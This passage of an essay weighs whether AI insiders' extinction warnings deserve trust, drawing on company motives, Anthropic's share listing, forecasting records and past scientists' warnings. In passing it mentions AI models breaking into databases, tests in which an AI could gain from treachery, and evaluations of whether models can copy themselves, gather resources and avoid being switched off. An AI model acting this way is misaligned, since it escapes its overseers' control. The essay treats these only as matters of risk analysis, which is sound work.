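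The dates make it very unlikely that these men made up the danger to sell their products. But even a sincere belief can serve the interests of the people who hold it. Seymour points out that fear of AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI, because its founders didn't want to leave the field to DeepMind. If dangerous people will build the technology anyway, careful people ought to build it first, and each company's leaders tend to see themselves as the careful ones. So the fear has helped to justify more AI development since before any of these companies had a product.

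Finally, Alexander argues that a corporate plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". Anthropic's stock-market listing partly tests this argument. When the company applied to sell shares in October 2026, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its filing devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Barbara Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

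The warning in Anthropic's prospectus didn't put investors off. The company raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and the price ended the first day 17% higher, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). So a company can warn of extinction and still succeed commercially, but this doesn't show that the warning helped. Buyers may have wanted a share of a fast-growing business and skipped those pages, and nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for without the warning. The filing is also a poor example of using warnings as marketing, because American law requires a company to tell buyers what could go wrong.

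Anthropic also gave investors some evidence for Alexander's side. Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company said its position on safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Donald Trump had already wondered aloud why AI executives were asking for rules that he thought would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Frightening the public is at least a risky business plan, but "incredibly dumb" goes too far, because the warnings have coincided with one of the largest share sales ever.

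Soares and Yudkowsky add that motives can't settle whether AI is dangerous, because people may benefit from talking about a danger that is also real. They are right, so critics need arguments about the machines too. Seymour offers one when he says that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, though a model that breaks into a company's database does the same damage whatever one calls its motive. But someone who can't judge such arguments has to rely partly on testimony, and should then consider the witnesses' motives.

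### Reasons to keep quiet

Most of an AI company's staff would be better off if the public felt calm about AI, which gives them a reason to play down the danger. Critics who look only for reasons to exaggerate overlook this incentive.

The most obvious reason for insiders to play down the danger is that they own shares in their company. On the morning Anthropic's shares began trading, Stephanie Palazzolo wrote in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that many employees would become millionaires, "if not billionaires". Someone with most of their wealth in one company's stock loses money if voters restrict its product. Companies usually stop staff from selling for some months after a listing, so the pressure lasts beyond the first day. It may weaken after that, because someone who has sold their shares has less to lose financially by offending a former employer.

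A stock market listing also makes executives more careful, because shareholders can sue when misleading statements cost them money. Anthropic lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noticed in *AI #192* that the company's message to investors differed from what it says elsewhere. Critics told Katie McQue (2026) in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* that being a public company will test Anthropic's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success.

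In September 2026 executives gained another reason to be cautious. On September 12 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Kaitlyn Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs argue that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly cheat their customers, who get less for their subscriptions. They want to represent every paying subscriber in the country.

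Amodei had anticipated the problem and, in his essay, asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption before starting work. Senator Josh Hawley, who had helped to run the 2023 hearings, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, doesn't deny the danger and said AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies governed its safety. His clients don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation. The Supreme Court has protected such requests since 1961, even when companies make them jointly and the law would hurt their competitors. Courts also require more than similar behaviour by competitors to find an illegal agreement, so four public statements on one day may not be enough.

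Under those rules, executives risk a lawsuit if they quietly agree to slow down, but they can lobby together for legislation fairly safely. The law therefore gives worried companies a reason to do what critics call regulatory capture, so lobbying by itself is poor evidence of a plot.

### What a costly warning proves

A statement against interest is one that harms the speaker's finances, position or reputation. American courts sometimes accept such statements as evidence when the speaker can't appear, on the theory that people seldom say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them.

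An invented example shows why it matters whether a warning costs an employee money. Suppose 10% of seriously worried employees would resign in public and lose $1 million in shares, but only 0.5% of unworried employees would. Worried employees are then 20 times as likely to resign this way, so such a resignation is strong evidence that the person is worried. Now suppose 60% of worried employees would sign an open letter that their boss has also signed, and 20% of unworried employees would sign it to please their colleagues. Worried employees are then only three times as likely to sign, so a signature is much weaker evidence.

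The losses from protesting are easy to overstate. David Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, predicted that Coxon would have another well-paid job in AI safety within about a week. He had no evidence about Coxon, but Jan Leike did move quickly from OpenAI to similar work at Anthropic. A protest can also bring fame, book contracts and invitations from senators. These gains should be subtracted from the losses, and the result differs from person to person. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of what he owned, while Hubinger and Marks aren't known to have lost anything.

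Even when making a statement costs someone a great deal of money, it shows only that they mean what they say. People have given up far more than shares for beliefs that turned out to be false.

### Biases that need no bad faith

An honest insider may still overestimate the danger. Anthropic's founders told investors that they started the company "in large part" to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. People who already feared AI had more reason to apply there than people who thought the fear was silly. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company of true believers, effective altruists and people hoping to profit from its listing. If most of Anthropic's alignment researchers are frightened, that is partly because the company hired people who were already frightened.

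The same selection removes people at the other extreme. Those who think building such systems is unforgivable won't take the job, and some employees who come to think so leave. Soares and Yudkowsky have never worked at a frontier AI company, and they tried to talk Altman and Musk out of founding one. A company like Anthropic therefore tends to employ people who think the danger from AI is serious enough to work on, but small or avoidable enough to justify continuing to build it.

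Colleagues also share arguments. Karpf is sure the warnings are sincere, but he thinks almost everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clear thinking that formed around Yudkowsky's essays. He compares the movement to Scientology and believes its members "have all talked themselves into" the same extreme conclusions, and that their careers, fortunes and romances are tied to the group.

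The comparison is unfair, and "almost everyone" is wrong, because Hinton, Bengio and Russell built their reputations in ordinary computer science. Karpf also says that Rationalists don't want governments to step in, yet in July more than a thousand company employees had used *Pacing the Frontier* to ask the American government for help. But he has a point about counting witnesses. If ten colleagues read the same essays, eat lunch together and then each estimate a 10% chance of extinction, their estimates aren't ten separate pieces of evidence and may be closer to one or two.

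People also enjoy believing their work is momentous. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that Silicon Valley has promoted a myth of brilliant men whose creations ordinary people can't comprehend, and that the men now believe it themselves. On this view, warning that your invention may end the world is a form of boasting. Calo wrote, more mildly, that the extinction story raises the status of the people closest to AI.

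Vanity probably makes some insiders too ready to believe that superintelligence is near, but it explains less well why they would expect it to be deadly. An engineer who wants to feel important can say that his work will cure cancer, which is just as grand and easier to tell his family. Vanity would more likely lead a researcher to believe that the work is historic and will turn out well. Bengio found it painful to change his mind because doing so threatened the value of his past work.

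### Executives, staff, former staff and academics

Executives have the strongest motives both to exaggerate the danger and to play it down. A frightening speech can attract investors and win regulators' goodwill, and a reassuring one can prevent a ban, so their general statements about the danger of AI are weak evidence either way. Their record before they had companies is better evidence of what they believe, and it suggests that Amodei, at least, has been worried for a long time. An executive who admits a specific fault in the company's own model is more credible than one who talks about the fate of humanity, because customers can hold the fault against the company.

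Current staff mostly have a financial incentive to stay silent or moderate what they say. When they do speak, a warning is more telling if it contradicts their employer and their managers would rather not hear it. An Anthropic researcher who gives a warning risks little, because the company's chief executive says similar things in public. A lack of warnings from a company's staff shouldn't reassure anyone much, particularly while they are waiting to sell their shares.

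Former staff have fewer reasons to hold back, and some have suffered consequences for speaking out, so there is little reason to doubt that they mean what they say. But they aren't a fair sample of their old colleagues, so their warnings don't show how many of those colleagues disagreed. People who leave a company contentedly rarely write publicly about it, and those who leave in alarm often move to organisations whose donors want to hear about the danger.

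Academics usually have the least money at stake, so a corporate plot doesn't easily explain the warnings from Hinton and Bengio. But academics still have interests. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI and depends on donors who share his concern. If Calo was right to expect donations for laboratories "willing to speak the language of longtermism", other academics may also be tempted to emphasize the danger.

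Sceptics have interests too. Emily Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun calls Amodei "deluded". LeCun now runs a company that competes with Amodei's for investors' money. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, reports that in June, while raising $1 billion for his own company, he predicted a "big bubble explosion" at rival AI laboratories unless they raised their prices. Tyler Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that much of the story that safety warnings are a paid deception has been promoted by people in the industry and political groups, who have their own reasons to want AI left unregulated. But LeCun held his opinions long before he had a company to fund, and this defends him as well as it defends Amodei, for whom Alexander makes the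 same argument.

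## How well have insiders predicted AI's progress?

Once a forecast's date has passed, outsiders can check it more easily than they can judge a speaker's motives. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, checked forecasts of the previous 18 months of AI progress. He compared four groups: the general public, superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions), AI experts, and the leaders of AI companies.

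Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders mostly overestimated it slightly. Todd thinks a listener would have done "pretty well" by assuming that whatever the leaders predicted in six months would take six to 18 months.

Some of the errors were very large. In August 2025, Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

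Almost nobody foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did predict it, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

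Todd blames two mistakes for predicting slower AI progress than occurred. After AI began improving faster in 2024, he guessed that future progress would fall halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores by treating a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points rather than a doubling. If that trend continued, a score of 10% would next rise to 20%, not 12%.

Forecasters predicted AI's economic effects more accurately. Most, including Todd, expected no large effects on growth or employment by now, and there have been none.

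### What the chief executives said

Todd's verdict on company leaders is the least reliable part of his comparison. The other groups answered precise questions, but the leaders made their predictions in interviews and speeches, so someone has to interpret what they meant before judging whether the predictions came true.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* collects some insiders' predictions. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it "increasingly likely" that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, but it did not. In January 2025 Dario Amodei forecast systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and that forecast has another year to come true. Sam Altman expected human-level AI during Donald Trump's second term, and Demis Hassabis expected it in five to ten years.

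By September 2026, the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger had settled five well-known forecasts in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) and marked four as missed. The misses included Musk's forecast, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by the end of that year. Five well-known forecasts aren't a fair sample, and "missed" includes forecasts that came true late. By August 2026, Claude was writing a large majority of the new code in Anthropic's products, so Amodei's forecast fits Todd's rule of thumb, at least at his own company.

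### The expert panel

A fairer comparison puts the same question to everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this since June 2025 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute's president, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, started collecting experts' political and economic forecasts in the 1980s. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that those experts barely beat chance. Tetlock later found a small group who did much better and named them superforecasters.

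LEAP's experts often underestimated how fast AI would progress. The median expert predicted that AI would score 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

The panel also provides a rough test of whether working in the industry helps people forecast AI's progress. The institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and industry staff, and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20. So industry staff and economists made much the same forecasts. But only 20 of the panel's industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chipmaker Nvidia, which is too few to show whether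 people who see unreleased models forecast better than those who don't.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey the institute ran that spring. One question asked about METR's "time horizon" for AI models. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert one hour. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

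The panel also forecast artificial general intelligence, which the institute defined as a commercially available system that beats a very good professional at nearly all the tasks in every desk job, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

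Superforecasters predicted 2047. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' forecast. Over the previous nine months, they had raised their forecast of AI's effect on society about twice as much as the experts had. Their poor record on AI up to 2025 may therefore not continue.

### The worried forecasters

At the start of 2025, a different group of 421 people forecast how the year would go for AI, and Epoch AI, a research organization, scored their forecasts. Most were recruited through the newsletter and X posts of a project called AI Digest, and most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly.

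| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on a test of fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on simple computer-use tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Score on professional hacking problems | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| OpenAI raises its rating of weapons-related risk to "high" | 30% chance | It did |
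| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

People who are alarmed about AI can evidently still forecast it well. This group was close on most of the tests, and its largest errors on AI's abilities and sales were underestimates. It overestimated how much the public would care. Within the group, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, and if anything were slightly less accurate.

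### The 2022 tournament

The forecasts discussed so far concern what AI can do and how much revenue it generates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction directly in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers.

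*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the forecasting tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then debated their forecasts in separate groups, before the organisers merged the groups and everyone debated and forecast again. Participants could win prizes for good arguments as well as for accuracy.

These median answers about AI come from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. "Catastrophe" means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

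| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and four months of argument barely changed that. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest this is because people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they can't soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everybody else was.

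The experts weren't a typical sample of their professions. Commenters on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and that half of the experts dropped out.

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried again with 22 people who disagreed even more. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change somebody's mind. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, put the gap between the groups at about 25 percentage points in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Even the best question they found would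 be expected to narrow that gap by only about one point.

Karger ruled out misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement, since the two sides had spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Much of their disagreement was about how soon AI might cause a disaster. When he asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of extinction or a comparable disaster from AI, and the worried group gave 40%.

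### What the later check found

The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by 2025. On four measures of AI progress, experts and superforecasters had both thought the actual results unlikely, but the experts had given them a higher average probability, 24.6% compared with 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

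The statistician Jacob Steinhardt got a similar result from a forecasting contest he ran between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters underestimated benchmark scores the most. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters still expected progress to be slower than it was.

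Across all 38 questions in the institute's check, though, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to green technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect their own field to advance quickly, and AI specialists happened to work in one that did. A simple formula that extended the current trend did better than the typical individual in either group.

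### Individual records

The best-known success is Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about the next five years that he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Collier (2026) reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo had foreseen the chatbot boom, American limits on selling chips to China (though he expected them two years later than they came), and a shift by 2025 from making models bigger to letting them work longer before they answer. He expected useful AI assistants in 2026 and no visible effect on economic growth by then.

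He also wrongly expected a flood of AI propaganda that would split the internet into separate political camps, and he thought new chip factories would open sooner than they did. He wrote the essay before he joined OpenAI, and says he worked out what people could do next with existing technology. So his success is evidence for the value of careful reasoning from public facts, not of inside access.

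*AI 2027*, the scenario he later wrote with others, predicted faster progress than has occurred. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by October Todd's estimate was 70% to 90%. But the scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It predicted that the largest would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

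Geoffrey Hinton made a famous prediction in 2016 that turned out to be wrong. He said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train and hire radiologists. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only reading images, and had the timing wrong. Software did become good at reading scans, but he had overlooked how much else radiologists do and how slowly hospitals change.

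Earlier insiders did worse, though they knew as much about AI as anyone alive. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, forecast in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

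Researchers' forecasts since then have not been consistently early or late. In 2016, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and in 2023 Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their dates about "just right" overall. By then AI could write school essays but still couldn't fold laundry. A review Kelsey Piper co-wrote found that language models had surprised both researchers and superforecasters in 2022 and 2023.

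### From speed to danger

The people who expected fast AI progress have mostly been right since 2021, and many of them also expect disaster. Whether their record on progress makes their forecast of disaster more credible depends on how the two forecasts are connected.

The pace of AI progress affects the risk partly because faster progress gives companies less time to learn how to align powerful AI and governments less time to prepare. Many reassuring forecasts relied on slow progress. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, and the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%. People who were calm because AI seemed far away now have good reason to be more concerned.

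In the invented example of five links to extinction, a 0.8 chance that powerful AI arrives gave a total of 5%. If an excellent forecasting record persuades a listener that powerful AI is certain, the total rises to 6.25%. If the listener also decides that haste makes alignment more likely to fail, and raises the probability of failure from 0.5 to 0.7, the total becomes 8.75%. The estimate would change much more for a listener who had given powerful AI only a 0.2 chance, rising from 1.25% to the same 8.75%.

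Supporters of the warnings can argue more broadly that a person whose picture of the world has produced several surprising and correct forecasts deserves some trust on the rest of that picture. Kokotajlo's essay is a good example. In it, he correctly predicted that safety researchers would set up situations in which an AI could gain from treachery, and that people would then argue about the confusing results. Asked how much his record should count in favour of *AI 2027*, he said "certainly not zero, but not infinite either", and added that the newer scenario depends on more technological changes than the old one.

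There is little evidence for that broader claim. In the tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the 38 settled questions and how likely they thought extinction was. Two researchers can both predict next year's test scores correctly but disagree about whether alignment will succeed, and a listener can't tell from those predictions which of them is right about alignment.

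Kokotajlo's forecasts were weakest on what people would do with AI, and Hinton's error was about hospitals rather than neural networks. A forecast of extinction also depends on how people, companies and governments act under pressure, the kind of behavior that even good forecasters of AI have found hard to predict. And anyone who always expects rapid progress will look wise in a decade when it happens. Simon and Minsky also expected rapid progress, but they were wrong because they made their predictions in a slower period.

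A good record of predicting AI's progress is therefore a reason to take someone seriously on when dangerous abilities might arrive, but a much weaker reason to take them seriously on whether those abilities would kill everyone.

### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast

Checking a forecaster's accuracy takes many predictions. If a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on 100 days, it should rain on about 30 of them. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to compare the forecasts with the outcome.

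Humanity's survival to 2100 would be little evidence of which group had judged the risk better. The superforecasters gave a 99.62% probability that AI would not cause human extinction by then, and the AI experts gave 97%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.03, meaning that survival was only 3% more probable on the superforecasters' view than on the experts'. Someone who began by thinking the two groups equally credible would, in 2100, favor the superforecasters by odds of about 51 to 49. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade is only slightly easier to test. If nothing has happened by 2036, he can say that he thought survival was much more likely than not.

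The tournament's organisers tried to get around this by paying people to predict what other participants would say about the distant future. Superforecasters were better at this than experts, and in both groups the people who did it best gave lower estimates of extinction risk. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a small community that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts. The method measures how well people know the group's views, which is useful for judging the risk only if those views are right.

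There is also little reason to expect more skilful forecasters to solve the problem. On the institute's ForecastBench, where guessing earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100, Harford reports that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and the best specialised AI system 68.8. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still have to learn how this success fades on less ordinary questions, and the question of extinction is far from ordinary.

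Forecasters can still test predictions about the steps that would come before a disaster. In the study of 22 people, the worried group's estimate of the risk would have changed most on learning whether an independent evaluator such as METR had concluded by 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and said that if it happened, their own estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

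## What happened when scientists warned about their own fields before?

Some earlier warnings about technology are old enough to compare with what happened, which nobody can do with a forecast of human extinction. The five well-known cases here had very different outcomes.

### The atomic bomb

In June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic bomb test, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory wrote a secret report for the American Secretary of War. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. The scientists wrote that the basic physics was common knowledge and that a country as large as the Soviet Union probably had uranium, so secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most. They thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to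 ten to draw even. They wanted to show the bomb to foreign representatives in a desert or on a barren island, because they thought countries shocked by a surprise attack would be unlikely to trust America to negotiate a ban.

Other insiders disagreed. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), a panel of four physicists that included Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" and added that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) counted the votes of 150 staff that July. Only 15% wanted the army to use the bomb in the most effective way, while 83% preferred some kind of demonstration. But the most popular option was a "military demonstration in Japan", which could have meant bombing a Japanese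 base.

When Franck took the report to Washington, an aide falsely told him that the Secretary of War was out of town. The physicist Leo Szilard tried again with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), in which he and 69 colleagues asked that America not use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. President Truman did not see the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017).

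The Soviet Union tested a bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after Hiroshima, so Franck's group was right about how soon the monopoly would end. But they expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT to take about ten years, and the one dropped on Nagasaki two months after their report was about that powerful. Nobody can know whether a demonstration would have led to a treaty. They also thought an arms race would probably lead to war between the nuclear powers, but after 80 years it has not.

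The historian Michael Gordin found in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the people with the most access to secret information tended to overestimate by the most how long the Soviets would take to build an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told senators in November 1945 that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. Szilard, who knew less, guessed six years. Groves knew that his side controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, but he had not allowed for Soviet spies or for Stalin's willingness to sacrifice everything else.

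Gordin thinks people who forecast artificial general intelligence face similar problems, with corporate instead of military secrecy and no agreed definition of what they are forecasting. The comparison is fair, and he says himself that the bomb was the easier case. But Groves was guessing how quickly a foreign rival would catch up, while staff at AI companies mostly forecast work they can see. His error is therefore a better guide to how far an American company should trust its guesses about China than to how far we should trust its staff's forecasts about their own work.

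### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A colleague, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium used in laboratories that also lives in the human gut. Berg postponed the work because, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he couldn't be certain that he and his staff were safe.

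In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked researchers everywhere to join them in postponing two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would attach genes from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. Other scientists had already put foreign genes into *E. coli*, and the group feared that altered *E. coli* would pass the new genes to bacteria that cause disease. They admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated". Everyone observed the pause, although many scientists protested.

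About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 to decide what to do next. The majority agreed to resume most work, with safeguards that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes four or five hands raised against the final statement. Two belonged to James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the letter asking for the pause. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, wrote that many of the hazards might prove "less serious and/or less probable than we now suspect".

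The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most recombinant DNA research, issued strict rules for it in June 1976. By 1977 specialists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ, and NIH relaxed its rules from January 1979. Berg and Singer wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that the people who had seen no risk at all were right. By then scientists had done millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health, and good high schools were teaching them.

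Worried AI researchers have borrowed the Asilomar name. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference there that produced 23 principles for AI. Sharing the name gives the later meeting too much credit, because the biologists left theirs with rules for specific experiments, and their main funder could withhold grants from anyone who ignored them. The biologists who asked for the pause in 1974 also offered to stop their own work, which hardly any signatory of the 2023 pause letter was in a position to do.

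### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. They were chemists at the University of California, Irvine, so they knew the chemistry but didn't depend on the industry for a living.

CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, which is why manufacturers liked them. Molina and Rowland argued that the gases therefore drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂). When the ClO meets a free oxygen atom, the chlorine is released (ClO + O → Cl + O₂) and can react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of molecules this way in the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light.

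The two men were challenging what the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning* calls a $28-billion-a-year industry. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in a 1975 advertisement to stop making the gases if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health by depleting ozone. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* presents this promise alongside a trade magazine's report that the company's chairman had called the theory "a load of rubbish". Another advertisement, quoted in EIA's *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, warned against letting a valuable industry be "hypothesized out of existence".

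Asking for more facts was reasonable, since in the 1970s nobody had detected a loss of ozone. But as DuPont explained, the theory predicted a gradual loss, so a few years without one proved little. In the meantime, scientists could test the theory's earlier steps. In 1976 James Anderson found chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reaction, in the stratosphere. The American government phased out most CFC spray cans in the same decade.

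In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Molina and Rowland had not predicted this loss, which depends on further reactions on icy clouds, so their warning had been too mild. In 1987 governments agreed to limit CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, and the next year DuPont said it would stop making them.

### The Challenger launch

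On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, urged NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber rings sealed the joints between sections of each booster. Cold rubber is stiff, and Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues feared the rings would not spring into place quickly enough to hold back the burning gas. The forecast was below freezing, and they had found the most soot behind a seal after the coldest launch so far, at 53°F.

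NASA's managers pointed out that soot had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F, so temperature might not be the cause. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company withdrew its objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

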